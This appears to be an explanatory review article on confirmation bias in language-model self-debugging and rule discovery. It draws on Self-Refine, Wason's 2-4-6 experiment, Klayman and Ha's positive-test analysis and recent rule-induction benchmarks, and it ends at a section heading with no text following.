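# Confirmation Bias in Language Model Self-Debugging: Why Models Reject Valid but Counterintuitive Rules

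## The self-debugging loop, and what counts as a valid but counterintuitive rule

In self-debugging, a large language model, a system that has learned to write by predicting text, produces a program or other answer, checks it, and revises it based on the check, often several times. This helps only if the check adds something the first attempt lacked.

Confirmation bias, the tendency to seek or interpret evidence in favour of what one already believes, interferes with self-debugging. A model that expects a certain answer may choose checks that the answer is bound to pass, or may assume that a failed check is itself faulty. The model is most likely to reject a correct rule when the rule looks wrong, because its expectations then conflict with the evidence. Psychologists have studied the bias in people since 1960. Research on language models is much newer, and researchers tend to use the term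 for several different failures.

### One pass through the loop

Suppose a programmer asks a model for a function that returns the median of a list of numbers, and specifies that for a list of even length, the median is the lower of the two middle values. The median of [1, 2, 3, 4] is then 2. Most people learned at school to average the two middle values, which gives 2.5, and a model has presumably seen that version far more often too. But the lower median is also an ordinary convention. Python's *statistics* module has median_low() for it as well as median(), which averages, and *torch.median* in the machine-learning library PyTorch returns the lower value.

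The model first generates a function. The function is then checked, perhaps by running it or just rereading it. The model criticises the attempt, identifying what is wrong and where, and revises it. A stopping rule ends the loop, usually when the function is judged correct or the rounds run out.

Two papers from 2023 gave this loop its present form. In *Teaching Large Language Models to Self-Debug*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2023) had the model write a program, explain in plain language what it does, and then write feedback on whether it is correct. The explanation step imitates "rubber duck debugging", in which programmers explain their code line by line to a toy duck to find mistakes. The method improved accuracy by 2–3% on Spider, a benchmark of database queries without tests, and by up to 12% where tests were available.

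The other paper stripped the loop down further. Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Refine*, used a single model M for every role. With x for the task, p for the prompt at each step, and ‖ for joining pieces of text, their procedure is:

- first answer: y₀ = M(p_gen ‖ x)
- feedback in round t: fbₜ = M(p_fb ‖ x ‖ yₜ)
- revision: yₜ₊₁ = M(p_refine ‖ x ‖ y₀ ‖ fb₀ ‖ … ‖ yₜ ‖ fbₜ)

M appears on every line, and the loop receives no outside input after x and the prompts. The revision prompt also includes all the earlier drafts and criticisms. Madaan and colleagues included them so that the model could avoid repeating its mistakes, but this also keeps the first answer in every revision prompt.

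Across seven tasks, such as rewriting dialogue and speeding up code, Self-Refine raised scores by about 20 percentage points on average. On school mathematics it made almost no difference. In 94% of cases there, ChatGPT's feedback was that everything looked good, although about a quarter of its first answers were wrong. When an outside source could tell the model that its current answer was incorrect, the gain rose above 5%. The models of 2023 are long out of date, but any loop that stops when the model approves its own answer will also stop when that approval is mistaken.

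### Oracle tests, self-generated tests and the model's own opinion

An oracle test pairs an input with an expected output that someone has established as correct. For the median function, a test might pair [1, 2, 3, 4] with the answer 2. A program that averages the two middle values returns 2.5, fails, and goes back for revision with the discrepancy attached, whatever the model's opinion. But an oracle test helps only when the disputed rule affects the expected output. The list [3, 1, 2] has the median 2 under either convention, so a program that averages passes that test as well. Chen and colleagues worked with MBPP, a benchmark of short Python problems with three tests each, and showed the model one test while holding back two. A program could pass the visible test and still be wrong, so the model had to judge whether to continue debugging.

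Real projects seldom supply an oracle test for every function, so the model often writes its own tests. *Revisit Self-Debugging with Self-Generated Tests for Code Generation* (Chen, Tao and colleagues, 2025) describes the steps. The model writes a program C and a set of tests, each with an input Xᵢ and an expected output Yᵢ. An executor runs C on Xᵢ to get the actual output Ỹᵢ. If the two outputs differ, the model receives the program, the input and both outputs, and writes a new program.

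The executor reports what the program actually does, but Yᵢ is only what the model believes the task requires. If the model wrongly expects 2.5, the correct function will fail the test. When oracle tests supplied a correct Yᵢ in place of the model's own, two rounds of debugging raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score from 77.0% to 86.0% and GPT-4o's from 76.5% to 83.1% on a version of MBPP with many more tests.

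Current systems vary widely in how much they depend on tests they write themselves. *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) examined six leading models of late 2025 working as agents on 500 real software issues. GPT-5.2 wrote new test files for only 2.4% of the issues and solved 71.8%, while MiniMax M2 wrote them for 98.6% and solved 61.0%. The test files also contained more statements that print a value than assertions that compare it with an expected one. If the function prints 2 for [1, 2, 3, 4], the model still has to decide whether 2 looks right, so much of this testing depends on the model's own judgment.

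In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) used the term intrinsic self-correction for a loop in which the model reviews its answer without outside information. They compared it with a loop that uses the true answer to decide when to stop. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, GPT-3.5 started at 75.9% accuracy. It reached 84.3% with the true answers and fell to 74.7% after two rounds without them. Part of that difference arises because the true answer keeps the loop from changing a solution that is already correct, rather than because the model's criticism is better.

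This makes oracle results an upper bound. *More Yap Less Meaning* (2026), a study of small language models, therefore treats a failure to improve with oracle access as proof that the model would also fail without it.

The survey *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (2024) classifies feedback as intrinsic or external, and counts code executors as external. Self-generated tests combine the two, since the code runs outside the model but the model supplies the expected output. For confirmation bias, the source of the expected output matters more than where the code runs.

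### What "valid" and "counterintuitive" mean

A rule is valid if it agrees with the specification and all the available evidence. If the specification did not include the sentence about even-length lists, 2.5 would be at least as good an answer as 2, and a model that averaged would be filling a gap in the specification rather than rejecting a rule.

Gaps of this sort account for many failures. In *How Specification Explicitness Shapes Failure in LLM-Generated Code*, Onagh and Nayebi (2026) had 72 participants build Python programs with a model's help. Requiring some participants to spell out constraints, edge cases, tie-breaking rules and exception handling cut failures on hidden tests by 47.2%, while a lighter structure for the request cut them by only 8.7%. It is therefore worth checking that the instructions contained the rule before diagnosing bias in a model.

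A rule is counterintuitive to a model if training leads the model to assign it a low probability before seeing the evidence. A rule that surprises people may not surprise a model. In *Compact Constraint Encoding for LLM Code Generation*, Tang (2026) used a practical definition, under which a coding constraint is counterintuitive if it forces the model away from its likely default. One example is a requirement to analyse Python code with text patterns alone when a standard parser is available. Tang labelled the constraints before running the models, so no constraint could be called counterintuitive just because a model had broken it. Models met over 99% of the conventional constraints, and compliance with the counterintuitive ones was 9 percentage points lower. The failures were concentrated in web page styling, so the average is a poor guide to any particular rule.

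Expectations of this kind are mostly useful. People usually take the median of an even-length list to be the average of its two middle values, and a model that doubts an unusual rule will often be right. Doubt is an error only when the rule is valid, and evidence that it is valid can take three forms.

*The user states the rule.* Here the user's statement is the evidence for the rule, and the model only has to follow it. In *LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics*, Thimmaiah, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave eleven models the complete rules of a small programming language and asked what its programs would do. In one version they swapped familiar meanings, so that "+" subtracted. In another they replaced the familiar symbols with letters from an obscure ancient script, which removed the old meanings instead of contradicting them. Accuracy was as high as 90% under the usual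 meanings, but fell by as much as 40 to 60 points as meanings changed and programs grew more complex. Misreading doesn't explain every failure, since Tang found models that restated a constraint correctly in their plan and then broke it in their code.

When the model infers the rule from examples, more than one rule can be valid at first. If the only example is that [1, 2, 3, 4] yields 2, the rule could be "take the lower median" or "average the middle values and round down". A further example, [1, 2, 8, 9] yielding 2, rules out the second rule, which would give 5. A model that still prefers an averaging rule after that is disregarding the evidence.

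A valid but counterintuitive rule may already be implemented in working code. For example, a function may sort a list of length n and return the item at position (n − 1) // 2, counting from zero and discarding any remainder. For four items, that is position 1, the lower middle value. The line is correct under the specification, but it looks like a bug to a reviewer who expects the two middle values to be averaged. The mistake here is a false negative, in which the reviewer labels a correct program "incorrect", and a revision that acts on that label breaks the code.

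### Wason's 2-4-6 experiment

*On the failure to eliminate hypotheses in a conceptual task* (Wason, 1960) provides the classic evidence that intelligent people can miss a simple valid rule. Wason told 29 psychology undergraduates that the numbers 2, 4, 6 conformed to a simple rule he had in mind. The rule was any three numbers in increasing order. To discover it, each student wrote down more triples and a reason for each, and Wason said whether each triple conformed. Students were to announce the rule only once they felt highly confident. If they were wrong, he told them so and they continued until they found the rule, gave up or had spent 45 minutes.

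Six of the 29 students announced the correct rule on their first try. Twenty-two announced a wrong one, most often "increasing by two", and one never announced a rule. *Failing to Falsify* (Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues, 2026), which adapted the game for language models, reports that 21 of the 29 eventually found the rule.

Wason classified the students' tests as compatible or incompatible with their guesses. For someone who believes the rule is "increasing by two", 8-10-12 is a compatible test. It fits both that guess and the true rule, so it cannot distinguish between them. The triple 1-17-23 is incompatible with the guess but still gets a yes, which refutes the guess. The I:C ratio is the number of incompatible tests divided by the number of compatible ones, so a higher ratio means less confirmatory testing. It averaged 1.79 among the six students who were right first time and 0.24 among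 the 22 who were wrong. Fifteen of those 22 tried no incompatible triples. The 22 also stopped earlier, after an average of 3.68 triples, compared with 8.0 for the successful group.

Six people is a small sample, and the ratio is a crude measure. For example, 6-4-2 counts as an incompatible test of "increasing by two", but the answer, no, doesn't rule out that guess, as Wason himself pointed out. Joshua Klayman and Young-Won Ha later argued that compatible tests can refute a guess when the true rule is narrower than the guess, so a low ratio does not by itself prove bias. Wason had chosen a rule so broad that confirming evidence was almost certain to mislead.

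The students' behavior after a wrong announcement is more relevant to self-debugging. In more than half of these cases, the student's next triple still fitted the rule that Wason had just declared wrong. Three students announced the same rule again in different words, apparently believing they had changed it. Of the 21 who eventually succeeded, 15 did so only after Wason had told them that an earlier answer was wrong. A model that reviews its own work unaided has no such oracle to tell it when an answer is wrong.

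Most of the students had probably not thought of "increasing order", whereas a model with a specification may have the correct rule in front of it and still end up with the wrong one. In the median task, this can happen in five ways. The model may test only lists of odd length, on which both conventions agree. It may misapply the rule, calculating the lower median of [1, 2, 3, 4] as 3, and then discard the rule because 3 does not match the example. It may misread the instructions, treating "the lower of the two" as a mistake and substituting the familiar definition. It may count its own verdict as evidence, so that approving 2.5 a second and a third time makes it more confident without any new evidence. Or it may write 2.5 into the tests as the expected output, so that the correct function fails and the averaging one passes.

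## Positive testing: why checking a guess may never refute it

A model that wrongly averages the two middle values of an even-length list might test its median function only on lists of odd length, where the mistake cannot show. Wason described similar behaviour in his students as seeking confirmation. Klayman and Ha (1987), in *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing*, instead attributed it to the positive test strategy, a general habit of trying cases that should fit if the guess is right. The habit doesn't require a wish to be right, and in many situations it is the quickest way to discover that a guess is wrong.

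"Seeking disconfirmation" can mean negative testing, which is trying cases that should not fit the rule if the guess is right, or it can mean trying the cases most likely to prove the guess wrong. Klayman and Ha complained that earlier debates had confused the two. In the 2-4-6 game, both approaches lead to the same tests, because Wason chose a rule much broader than the guesses people tend to make from his example. In other tasks they can conflict, and the better test depends on how the guess relates to the true rule.

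### The five relations between a guess and the true rule

Let H be the set of cases that fit the guess, and R the set that fit the true rule. A tester picks a case and hears "yes" if it belongs to R and "no" if it doesn't. Only two results refute the guess. A "no" for a case in H shows that H includes a case that breaks the true rule, and a "yes" for a case outside H shows that H omits a case that fits it. The other two results agree with the guess but do not prove it, since they can also occur when the guess is wrong.

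The table takes "numbers rising by two" as the guess and varies the true rule.

| Relation | Example of R | Can a positive test refute H? | Can a negative test refute H? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical | Numbers rising by two | No | No |
| H too narrow | Any increasing numbers | No | Yes: 2-4-7 gets a "yes" |
| H too broad | Consecutive even numbers | Yes: 1-3-5 gets a "no" | No |
| Partial overlap | Three even numbers | Yes: 1-3-5 gets a "no" | Yes: 4-6-2 gets a "yes" |
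| Disjoint | Decreasing numbers | Yes, every time | Yes: 6-4-2 gets a "yes" |

Wason's students were in the second row, where a positive test always gets a "yes". In the third row, which is the reverse case, a tester who followed the popular advice to look for counterexamples outside the guess would learn nothing, because any triple that breaks "rising by two" also breaks "consecutive even numbers". The last row can't occur in Wason's game as long as the guess fits the starting triple, because H and R then share at least that triple.

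The first row, where H and R are identical, matters most for rejected rules. Every truthful answer then agrees with the guess, so a model that drops a correct rule because of a test has either received a false answer or misjudged what its rule predicts.

In code, a function such as the median returns exactly one output for each input, so a case is an input paired with an output. A wrong function therefore can't be simply too narrow or too broad. It returns the wrong output for some or all inputs, and a positive test can always refute it if the tester picks one of those inputs and has a trustworthy expected output. In the median task, the specified output for [1, 2, 3, 4] is 2, the lower of the two middle values, but a function that averages them returns 2.5.

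Wason's problem arises again with functions that accept or reject inputs. Suppose a specification allows letters and digits in usernames, but the model's function accepts only letters. Every all-letter name the model tries will pass. The mistake shows only when the model tries a name like "anna7", which the function should reject if the model's guess is right.

### The 2-4-6 game in probabilities

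Suppose a player considers only two rules. H, "even numbers rising by two", has a probability of 0.9, and R, "any increasing numbers", has 0.1. Bayes' rule multiplies each probability by the chance of the observed answer under that rule, then rescales the results to add up to 1.

The player tries 8-10-12 and hears "yes". Both rules predicted that answer with certainty, so:

P(H | yes) = (0.9 × 1) / (0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 1) = 0.9

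H is still at 0.9 and R at 0.1, and trying 20-22-24 and 100-102-104 as well would not change that. A player who feels surer after the tenth "yes" has no new evidence to justify it.

Now the player tries 1-2-3. H predicts "no" and R predicts "yes". If the answer is "yes":

P(H | yes) = (0.9 × 0) / (0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 1) = 0

The "yes" raises the probability of R from 0.1 to 1. A "no" would also have settled the matter, by eliminating R. But the test is easy to pass over because the player expects a "no" with 90% probability, so it can feel like wasting a turn on a triple that obviously doesn't fit.

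The advantage disappears if the rival rule is narrower than the guess. Suppose the remaining 0.1 belongs to "even numbers rising by two, where the first divides the third". Both rules now predict "no" for 1-2-3, so that test doesn't change the probabilities. The positive test 8-10-12 does decide between the rules, because 8 does not divide 12. A player who doesn't know whether the guess is too narrow or too broad has reason to try both kinds of test.

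### When positive tests are the better bet

Klayman and Ha also asked which kind of test is more likely to refute a guess when the tester cannot know the relation in advance. Let t be the share of all cases that fit the true rule, and h the share that fit the guess. Let z⁺ be the chance that a positive test refutes the guess, and z⁻ the chance that a negative test does. The definitions give:

z⁺ = 1 − t/h + z⁻ × (1 − h)/h

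If the guess is about the right size, so that h equals t, this reduces to:

z⁺ = z⁻ × (1 − t)/t

Whenever the true rule covers less than half of all cases, z⁺ is then larger than z⁻. Suppose 10 of 100 possible inputs crash a program, and a programmer's guess about the cause picks out 10 inputs, 5 of which do crash it. Testing an input the programmer expects to crash refutes the guess 50% of the time. Testing one of the other 90 refutes it only if the input is among the 5 crashes the guess missed, which happens about 5.6% of the time. The positive test is therefore nine times as likely to reveal the error.

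The properties that people investigate are usually rare. Klayman and Ha gave schizophrenia and stars with planets as examples, and even "increasing numbers" covers only one triple in six. The difference in size between the guess and the rule misled Wason's students. "Rising by two" covers a tiny fraction of the triples that "increasing" does, so the assumption that h equals t fails badly.

The choice of test can also depend on which mistake is worse. A personnel director who fears hiring an incompetent person should check the applicants judged competent, which is positive testing. A doctor tracing a dangerous infection should check people who tested negative, because a missed case is worse than a false alarm.

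A tester who already has cases known to fit the rule can also catch a guess that is too narrow by checking whether it covers each of them. Under the same assumptions about size and rarity, Klayman and Ha showed that this finds omissions more often than negative testing does. A model with worked examples in its specification already has such cases. Wason's students started with only one, and it fitted almost every rule they thought of.

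### A word game that calls for negative tests

*FALSIFYBENCH* (Bertolazzi, Tentori and Bernardi, 2026) introduces a game for language models in which the first guess is usually too narrow. The game uses words instead of numbers, partly because models have very likely seen the 2-4-6 puzzle in training. The hidden rule is a broad category such as "animal". The player sees three items from a narrower category inside it, such as the vertebrates "pocketed bat", "skimmer" and "tarsier". The categories come from WordNet, a database that arranges English words from general to specific.

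On each turn the player can test or guess. To test, it names three new items, states its current hypothesis and explains its choice, and then learns whether all three items conform. To guess, it names the category and learns whether it is right. The game ends with a correct guess or after 20 turns. A separate copy of the same model acts as referee, with the hidden category in its prompt. If the category is wider than "vertebrate", a player that believes the rule is "vertebrate" can name frogs and eagles until the turns run out and always be told they conform. Only a test that includes an invertebrate, such as a beetle, can show that the category is wider.

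Twelve models played 100 games each. GPT-5.2-Chat won 75% and GPT-OSS-120B won 68%, the two highest rates. Both write out reasoning before they answer. The best model without such reasoning, DeepSeek-V3.1, won 41%. However, the small reasoning models GPT-5-Nano and Qwen3.5-9B won only 12% and 21%, less than any non-reasoning model.

Bertolazzi and colleagues measured confirmation bias as the share of tests that were positive. The referee copy labeled each test by judging from the player's stated reasons whether the player expected the items to fit. Positive tests made up 66–82% of tests by non-reasoning models, but 27.3% of those by GPT-5.2-Chat. Across the twelve models, the rank correlation between this share and success was −0.78, where −1 would mean that one ranking exactly reversed the other.

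Twelve models are few, so the researchers also fitted a logistic regression to all 1,200 games:

log-odds of success = 1.955 − 4.148 × (share of positive tests) − 0.123 × (referee error) + (a term for the model)

The referee-error variable was 1 if a human check of two sampled turns per game found the referee wrong, and 0 otherwise. For a typical model with no detected referee error, these coefficients imply an 88% chance of success when no tests are positive, 47% when half are, and 10% when all are. The effect of referee errors was indistinguishable from zero, so bad feedback doesn't seem to explain the failures, although checking only two turns per game must have missed some mistakes.

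The regression doesn't prove that positive tests caused the losses, because it doesn't control for the hidden category. "Artifact" was by far the hardest category, with most models winning 0–30% of those games, and it also had the largest share of positive tests. "Animal" was easy for most reasoning models, and GPT-5.2-Chat won every game in it. A difficult category could plausibly make it harder both to think of a good negative test and to win.

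The share of positive tests is also only a proxy, as Klayman and Ha's table shows. Bertolazzi and colleagues therefore had GPT-5-Mini, itself one of the players, label the relation between the current guess and the hidden category on each turn. For almost every model, the guess was too narrow on more than half of the test turns, as the design intended. They also used the labels to count how often a test refuted the guess. This rate ranged from 18.0% for Llama-4-Maverick to 59.2% for GPT-OSS-20B, and its correlation with the share of positive tests was −0.94. In this game, then, negative testing was the way to expose a wrong guess. But GPT-5.2-Chat won the most games with a refutation rate of 49.5%, so a higher refutation rate did not always mean more wins.

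Llama-4-Maverick used repeated guessing as a substitute for negative testing. It made an average of 6.92 guesses per game, more than any other model, and the referee told it when a guess was incorrect. Wason's students were also told when their guesses were wrong.

### Thinking mode raises success without more negative tests

Jhaveri and colleagues removed that help from their number game. For 45 turns, the model alternates between announcing a rule and testing a triple. It gets feedback on whether each triple fits the hidden rule, but not on whether its announced rules are correct. An episode counts as a success if another model judges that any announced rule matches the hidden one.

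The 80 test episodes come from four groups of four rules. Each starting triple satisfies all four rules in its group, and each rule is the hidden one in some episodes. For example, −9, 55, −71 satisfies "all odd", "the middle number is the largest", "mixed signs" and "at least one multiple of 3". A model that sees this triple can't tell which of the four rules is hidden without testing.

For each test, a coding model translated the latest announcement into a Python function, and running that function on the triple showed whether the test was compatible with the guess. If episode e contains Iₑ incompatible and Cₑ compatible tests up to the first correct announcement, the ratio for a model is:

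I:C = (sum of Iₑ over all episodes) / (sum of Cₑ over all episodes)

A ratio of 0.14 means one incompatible test for every seven compatible ones. Unsolved episodes weigh heavily in the ratio because they contribute every test in the game, while solved episodes contribute only the tests before the correct announcement.

Jhaveri and colleagues tested eight models, three of them both with and without thinking mode, in which a model writes a long reasoning trace before it answers. This gave eleven settings. With the plain instructions, success ranged from 6% for Qwen3-8B without thinking to 73% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Every ratio was below 1, so the models favoured compatible tests in all eleven settings. These results are better than those on WILT, a 2024 benchmark with 50 hidden rules about three numbers, where the best model found 26% of the rules with up to 30 tests, but the comparison is loose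 because the rules and procedures differ.

Higher I:C ratios were associated with higher success across models and prompts. The three Qwen3 models, which can run with or without thinking, are a more complicated case. The table shows how many of 80 episodes each model solved with its first announcement, before any test, and how many it solved later.

| Model | Thinking | Solved at once | Solved after testing | Success | I:C ratio |
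|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Off | 1 | 4 | 6% | 0.35 |
| Qwen3-8B | On | 7 | 10 | 21% | 0.15 |
| Qwen3-14B | Off | 14 | 4 | 23% | 0.72 |
| Qwen3-14B | On | 10 | 17 | 34% | 0.19 |
| Qwen3-32B | Off | 18 | 8 | 33% | 0.50 |
| Qwen3-32B | On | 12 | 21 | 41% | 0.14 |

Thinking raised success at every model size, while the ratio fell by more than half. With thinking on, the two larger models solved fewer episodes on the first announcement and many more after testing, so luckier first announcements don't explain the improvement. By the usual measure these models had become more biased, yet their tests helped them more. Jhaveri and colleagues concluded that reduced confirmation bias did not cause the gains from thinking.

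Qwen3-14B without thinking shows the opposite combination. Its ratio of 0.72 was the highest of the eleven settings, slightly above Gemini 2.5 Pro's 0.66, but it went on to find the rule in only 4 of the 66 episodes it had not solved with its first announcement. GPT-4o solved nine episodes with its first announcement and none of the other 71.

A test result helps only if the model works out what follows from it and then thinks of a better rule. Thinking mode probably improves those steps, even if it makes the choice of tests more conservative. People can show a similar pattern. Klayman and Ha describe a version of Wason's game in which the experimenter sorted triples into two named classes instead of answering yes or no. Players ran even fewer negative tests than usual but succeeded much more often.

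### What the I:C ratio leaves out

The ratio may also be a poor measure of bias here. Bertolazzi and colleagues object that the number game doesn't take Klayman and Ha's analysis into account. Its starting triples don't come from a strict subset of the hidden rule, and it doesn't track how the model's guess relates to that rule from turn to turn. Without that information, nobody can tell whether a compatible test was wasted or was the best test available.

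In one of the rule groups, the triple −27, 8, 27 satisfies both "exactly two odd" and "at least one odd". Suppose the first is the hidden rule and the model announces the second, which is too broad. The compatible test 1, 3, 5 gets a "no" and refutes the guess. Any incompatible test must consist of three even numbers, which get a "no" under either rule and so cannot refute it. Yet the I:C ratio would count 1, 3, 5 as confirmatory and give a better score for testing three even numbers.

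Jhaveri and colleagues acknowledge that positive tests can refute a guess, but defend Wason's measure by arguing that their hidden rules are generally broad. The rule "at least one odd" is broad, covering seven-eighths of all triples in the game's range, but "all cube numbers", from the same group, covers fewer than one in 10,000.

The solved episodes give another reason to doubt that incompatible tests produce success. If they did, a model's solved episodes should contain relatively more of them than its unsolved ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro fits this pattern, with a ratio of 0.85 in solved episodes and 0.56 in unsolved ones. But in thinking mode, the ratio was lower in solved episodes for both Qwen3-8B (0.10 against 0.15) and Qwen3-14B (0.13 against 0.19).

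The evidence that positive testing hurts is therefore much stronger for the word game, which was designed to make positive tests uninformative, than for the mixed rules of the number game. Neither correlation may hold for code, because the relation between a wrong guess and the right rule varies from bug to bug.

### Newer models and the value of remembering

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have all released much stronger models since these experiments. ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of turn-based puzzle games, gives an idea of their abilities. The games come without instructions, so a player has to discover the rules and even the goal by acting. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026), GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in the standard setup and 99.9% in another.

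In the standard setup, the model carries whatever notes it has written from one move to the next. The other setup, which ARC Prize calls a provider adapter, also preserves the model's internal reasoning between requests and condenses long histories. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already described a similar effect in GPT-5.6 Sol. With its reasoning retained, GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels of a game in which no leading model on the public leaderboard had solved more than the first.

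*ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports scores from December. With the adapter, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% and Gemini 4 Argon scored 97.5%. In the standard setup, Claude Fable 5.2 led with 81.2%, while GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% and Gemini 4 Argon scored 49.8%.

These results are relevant to the number game because Jhaveri and colleagues deleted each reasoning trace before the next turn. A thinking model's context kept its earlier triples, announcements and answers, but not the rival rules it had considered. If memory matters as much there as it does in ARC-AGI-3, the thinking models' scores understate what they could have done. The same applies to debugging loops that pass on only the latest program and its test results.

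Current models can clearly discover unfamiliar rules by experiment, but ARC-AGI-3 scores don't show whether they do so by negative testing. The scores measure how well a player completes the games, without classing its moves as positive or negative tests. Positive testing may also be more informative in these games than in Wason's 2-4-6 game. A player who acts on a wrong theory will often fail to finish the level, and that failure is evidence against the theory. In the 2-4-6 game, every triple that rises by two fits the rule, so a player who tries only such triples never sees the guess "rising by two" fail.

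### Refuted guesses and bad replacements

Choosing better tests would not have prevented every failure in the word game. Models spent a larger share of their turns in lost games than in won games on guesses that partly overlapped the hidden category. For GPT-5.2-Chat, the difference was 27 percentage points. Positive and negative tests can both refute such a guess, so a preference for positive tests doesn't explain why the model failed to find the category.

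Some guesses had nothing to do with meaning, such as that all the words began with the same letter or had the same number of syllables. Bertolazzi and colleagues found at least one such guess in 92.0% of GPT-5.2-Chat's lost games and 97.6% of GLM-5's. But lost games run for the full 20 turns, while GPT-5.2-Chat's wins took 5.6 on average, so a model has many more chances to make such a guess in a game it loses. Models may turn to these guesses after running out of sensible ones, rather than lose because of them.

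Stronger models sometimes had the right category but lost because they dropped it too early or kept testing until the turns ran out. Louapre (2026) found similar hesitation in *Can LLMs Play the Game of Science?*, in which twelve models played a version of Eleusis, a card game where a player works out a secret rule by laying down cards and seeing which ones fit. Each model played 78 rounds of up to 30 turns, with three deals for each of 26 rules. Early correct guesses earned more points, and each wrong guess lost two. GPT-5.2 solved 95% of its rounds, but on average it held the correct rule for 3.5 turns before committing to it.

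Most models were overconfident. When they reported 80% confidence in a rule, they were often right only about 20% of the time. Louapre did not measure whether the models preferred cards that fitted their guesses, so the study can't show that positive testing caused the overconfidence. One round does show how guesses become too narrow. The rule was that ranks repeat in pairs. Claude Haiku 4.5 found this but added that spades and diamonds must alternate and that no rank may return later. Cards that satisfy all of these conditions also satisfy the real rule, so playing them could never reveal that the extra conditions were unnecessary.

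One word game that GPT-5.2-Chat lost shows that good tests may achieve little. The hidden category was "artifact", and the first items were a relay, a primary coil and a solenoid. The model began by testing devices that use coils. It then ran two good negative tests. A capacitor, a resistor and a diode conformed, which ruled out coils, and then a gear, a spring and a pulley conformed, which ruled out electricity. By turn 10 its hypothesis was "man-made components or parts of engineered systems", and it only needed to broaden this to all man-made objects. On turn 14 a desk, a sofa and a lamp also conformed. The model never guessed "man-made objects", although nine of its 14 tests were negative.

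On turn 12, GPT-5.2-Chat considered whether every word had to contain the letter "o", and tested "chair", "car" and "computer". The referee replied that all three conformed to the hidden rule. This refuted the idea, because "chair" and "car" have no "o". But the model wrote that all three words contained the letter, and submitted that rule as its next guess.

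## Rule induction from examples: rejecting a correct rule by misapplying it

Sometimes a programmer supplies the tests, for example by giving the model eight lists with the output for each and asking for the function that produced the outputs. The model proposes a rule, checks it against the examples and revises it. As with tests the model chooses itself, a correct rule can fail this check only if the model misapplies it or an example is wrong.

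### Hypothesis refinement

Qiu, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Phenomenal Yet Puzzling*, studied a procedure called iterative hypothesis refinement. Each round has four steps:

1. The model reads the examples and proposes N rules.
2. An interpreter, which is a program that carries out rules mechanically, applies each rule to every example.
3. The procedure keeps the rule with the highest score, where the score is the share of examples on which the rule gives the expected output.
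4. If that rule still fails on some examples, the model sees those inputs with their expected and actual outputs, and proposes N new rules.

The loop stops when a rule scores 1 or after T rounds. Qiu and colleagues ran up to three rounds with up to five rules per round, using the 2023 version of GPT-4.

The researchers used four datasets. In ACRE, the model works out which objects set off a machine. In MiniSCAN, it writes a grammar that translates made-up words into sequences of colours. In List Functions and MiniARC, it finds rules that transform number lists and small coloured grids, respectively. A task counted as solved only if the rule gave the right output for every held-back example. The researchers then had GPT-4, instead of the interpreter, apply its own rules to the same examples.

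| Dataset | Held-back examples per task | Solved without stating a rule | Solved when the interpreter applied GPT-4's rule | Solved when GPT-4 applied it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACRE | 4 | 28.0% | 59.0% | 47.0% |
| MiniSCAN | 10 | 0% | 85.0% | 0% |
| List Functions | 8 | 39.6% | 61.2% | 50.0% |
| MiniARC | 3 | 13.8% | 14.6% | 5.4% |

GPT-4 often found a good rule that it could not reliably follow. GPT-3.5 and Claude 2 showed the same drop on all four datasets.

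The collapse on MiniSCAN is partly due to the strict scoring. GPT-4 still got 67.6% of the individual outputs right, compared with 93.3% for the interpreter. At that accuracy, GPT-4 would get all ten outputs right only about 2% of the time if its errors were independent. But a loop that accepts a rule only when every example matches is just as strict.

### How one slip can eliminate the true rule

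Suppose a model has to discover the lower-median rule from four examples:

- [1, 2, 3, 4] → 2
- [4, 1, 9, 6, 2] → 4
- [9, 1, 8, 2] → 2
- [4, 7, 5, 6] → 5

The model proposes two rules. Both sort the list and return the middle value if there is one. For lists of even length, rule A returns the lower of the two middle values, and rule B averages them and rounds down. Rule A fits all four examples. Rule B fails on the third, where the middle values are 2 and 8, because it returns 5 instead of 2. An interpreter would score A at 4/4 and B at 3/4, and the loop would end with the right rule.

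Now suppose the model checks the rules and forgets to sort the third list. It takes 1 and 8 as the middle values and calculates that rule A returns 1. The expected output is 2, so A also scores 3/4. A model that requires a perfect score will reject both rules. One that breaks the tie by plausibility will probably keep B, because averaging is the familiar convention.

In the next round, the model tries to repair B's one failure, perhaps by adding "unless the list contains an 8, in which case return 2". The patched rule fits all four examples, so the loop stops, but the rule returns 5 for [1, 3, 7, 9], where the answer should be 3. Qiu and colleagues saw GPT-4 make patches like this. In one task it first proposed removing the value 2 from a list, then revised this to removing 6 if present and otherwise 2. GPT-4 seldom started again with a different idea.

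The risk grows with the number of examples. Let a be the probability that the model applies a correct rule correctly to one example, and k the number of examples. If errors are independent:

P(the correct rule passes every check) = aᵏ

With a = 0.95, the correct rule passes eight checks 66% of the time and fourteen checks 49% of the time. Extra examples should make the right rule easier to identify, but they also give an unreliable checker more chances to reject it.

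A model can misapply a rule simply by skipping a step. In a case from *Beyond Factual Knowledge* (2026), a benchmark of invented rules, a "big fox" starts with seven "ashen frosts". Entering a certain garden makes it starve, starving costs it three "forbidden voids", and each lost void costs it two frosts. The answer is 7 − 3 × 2 = 1. The model had all of these rules but stopped after the first and answered 7. If it had been checking the rules against an example with the answer 1, it would have wrongly concluded that they didn't match.

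It is less certain how often models discard correct rules this way. Qiu and colleagues tested whether GPT-4 could apply rules to held-back examples, where it couldn't see the expected output. A model checking a rule against known examples can see the output, which may bias its answer towards it. That would hide some errors in applying the rule, but it would also let wrong rules pass. The most direct evidence is their comparison with Self-Refine, in which GPT-4 judged its own rules. Self-Refine solved 52% of the List Functions tasks and none of MiniSCAN, compared with 61.2% and 85% for refinement with an interpreter. Because GPT-4 also had to apply the final rule in the Self-Refine version, we can't tell from these figures how many correct rules it rejected.

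### When an example is wrong

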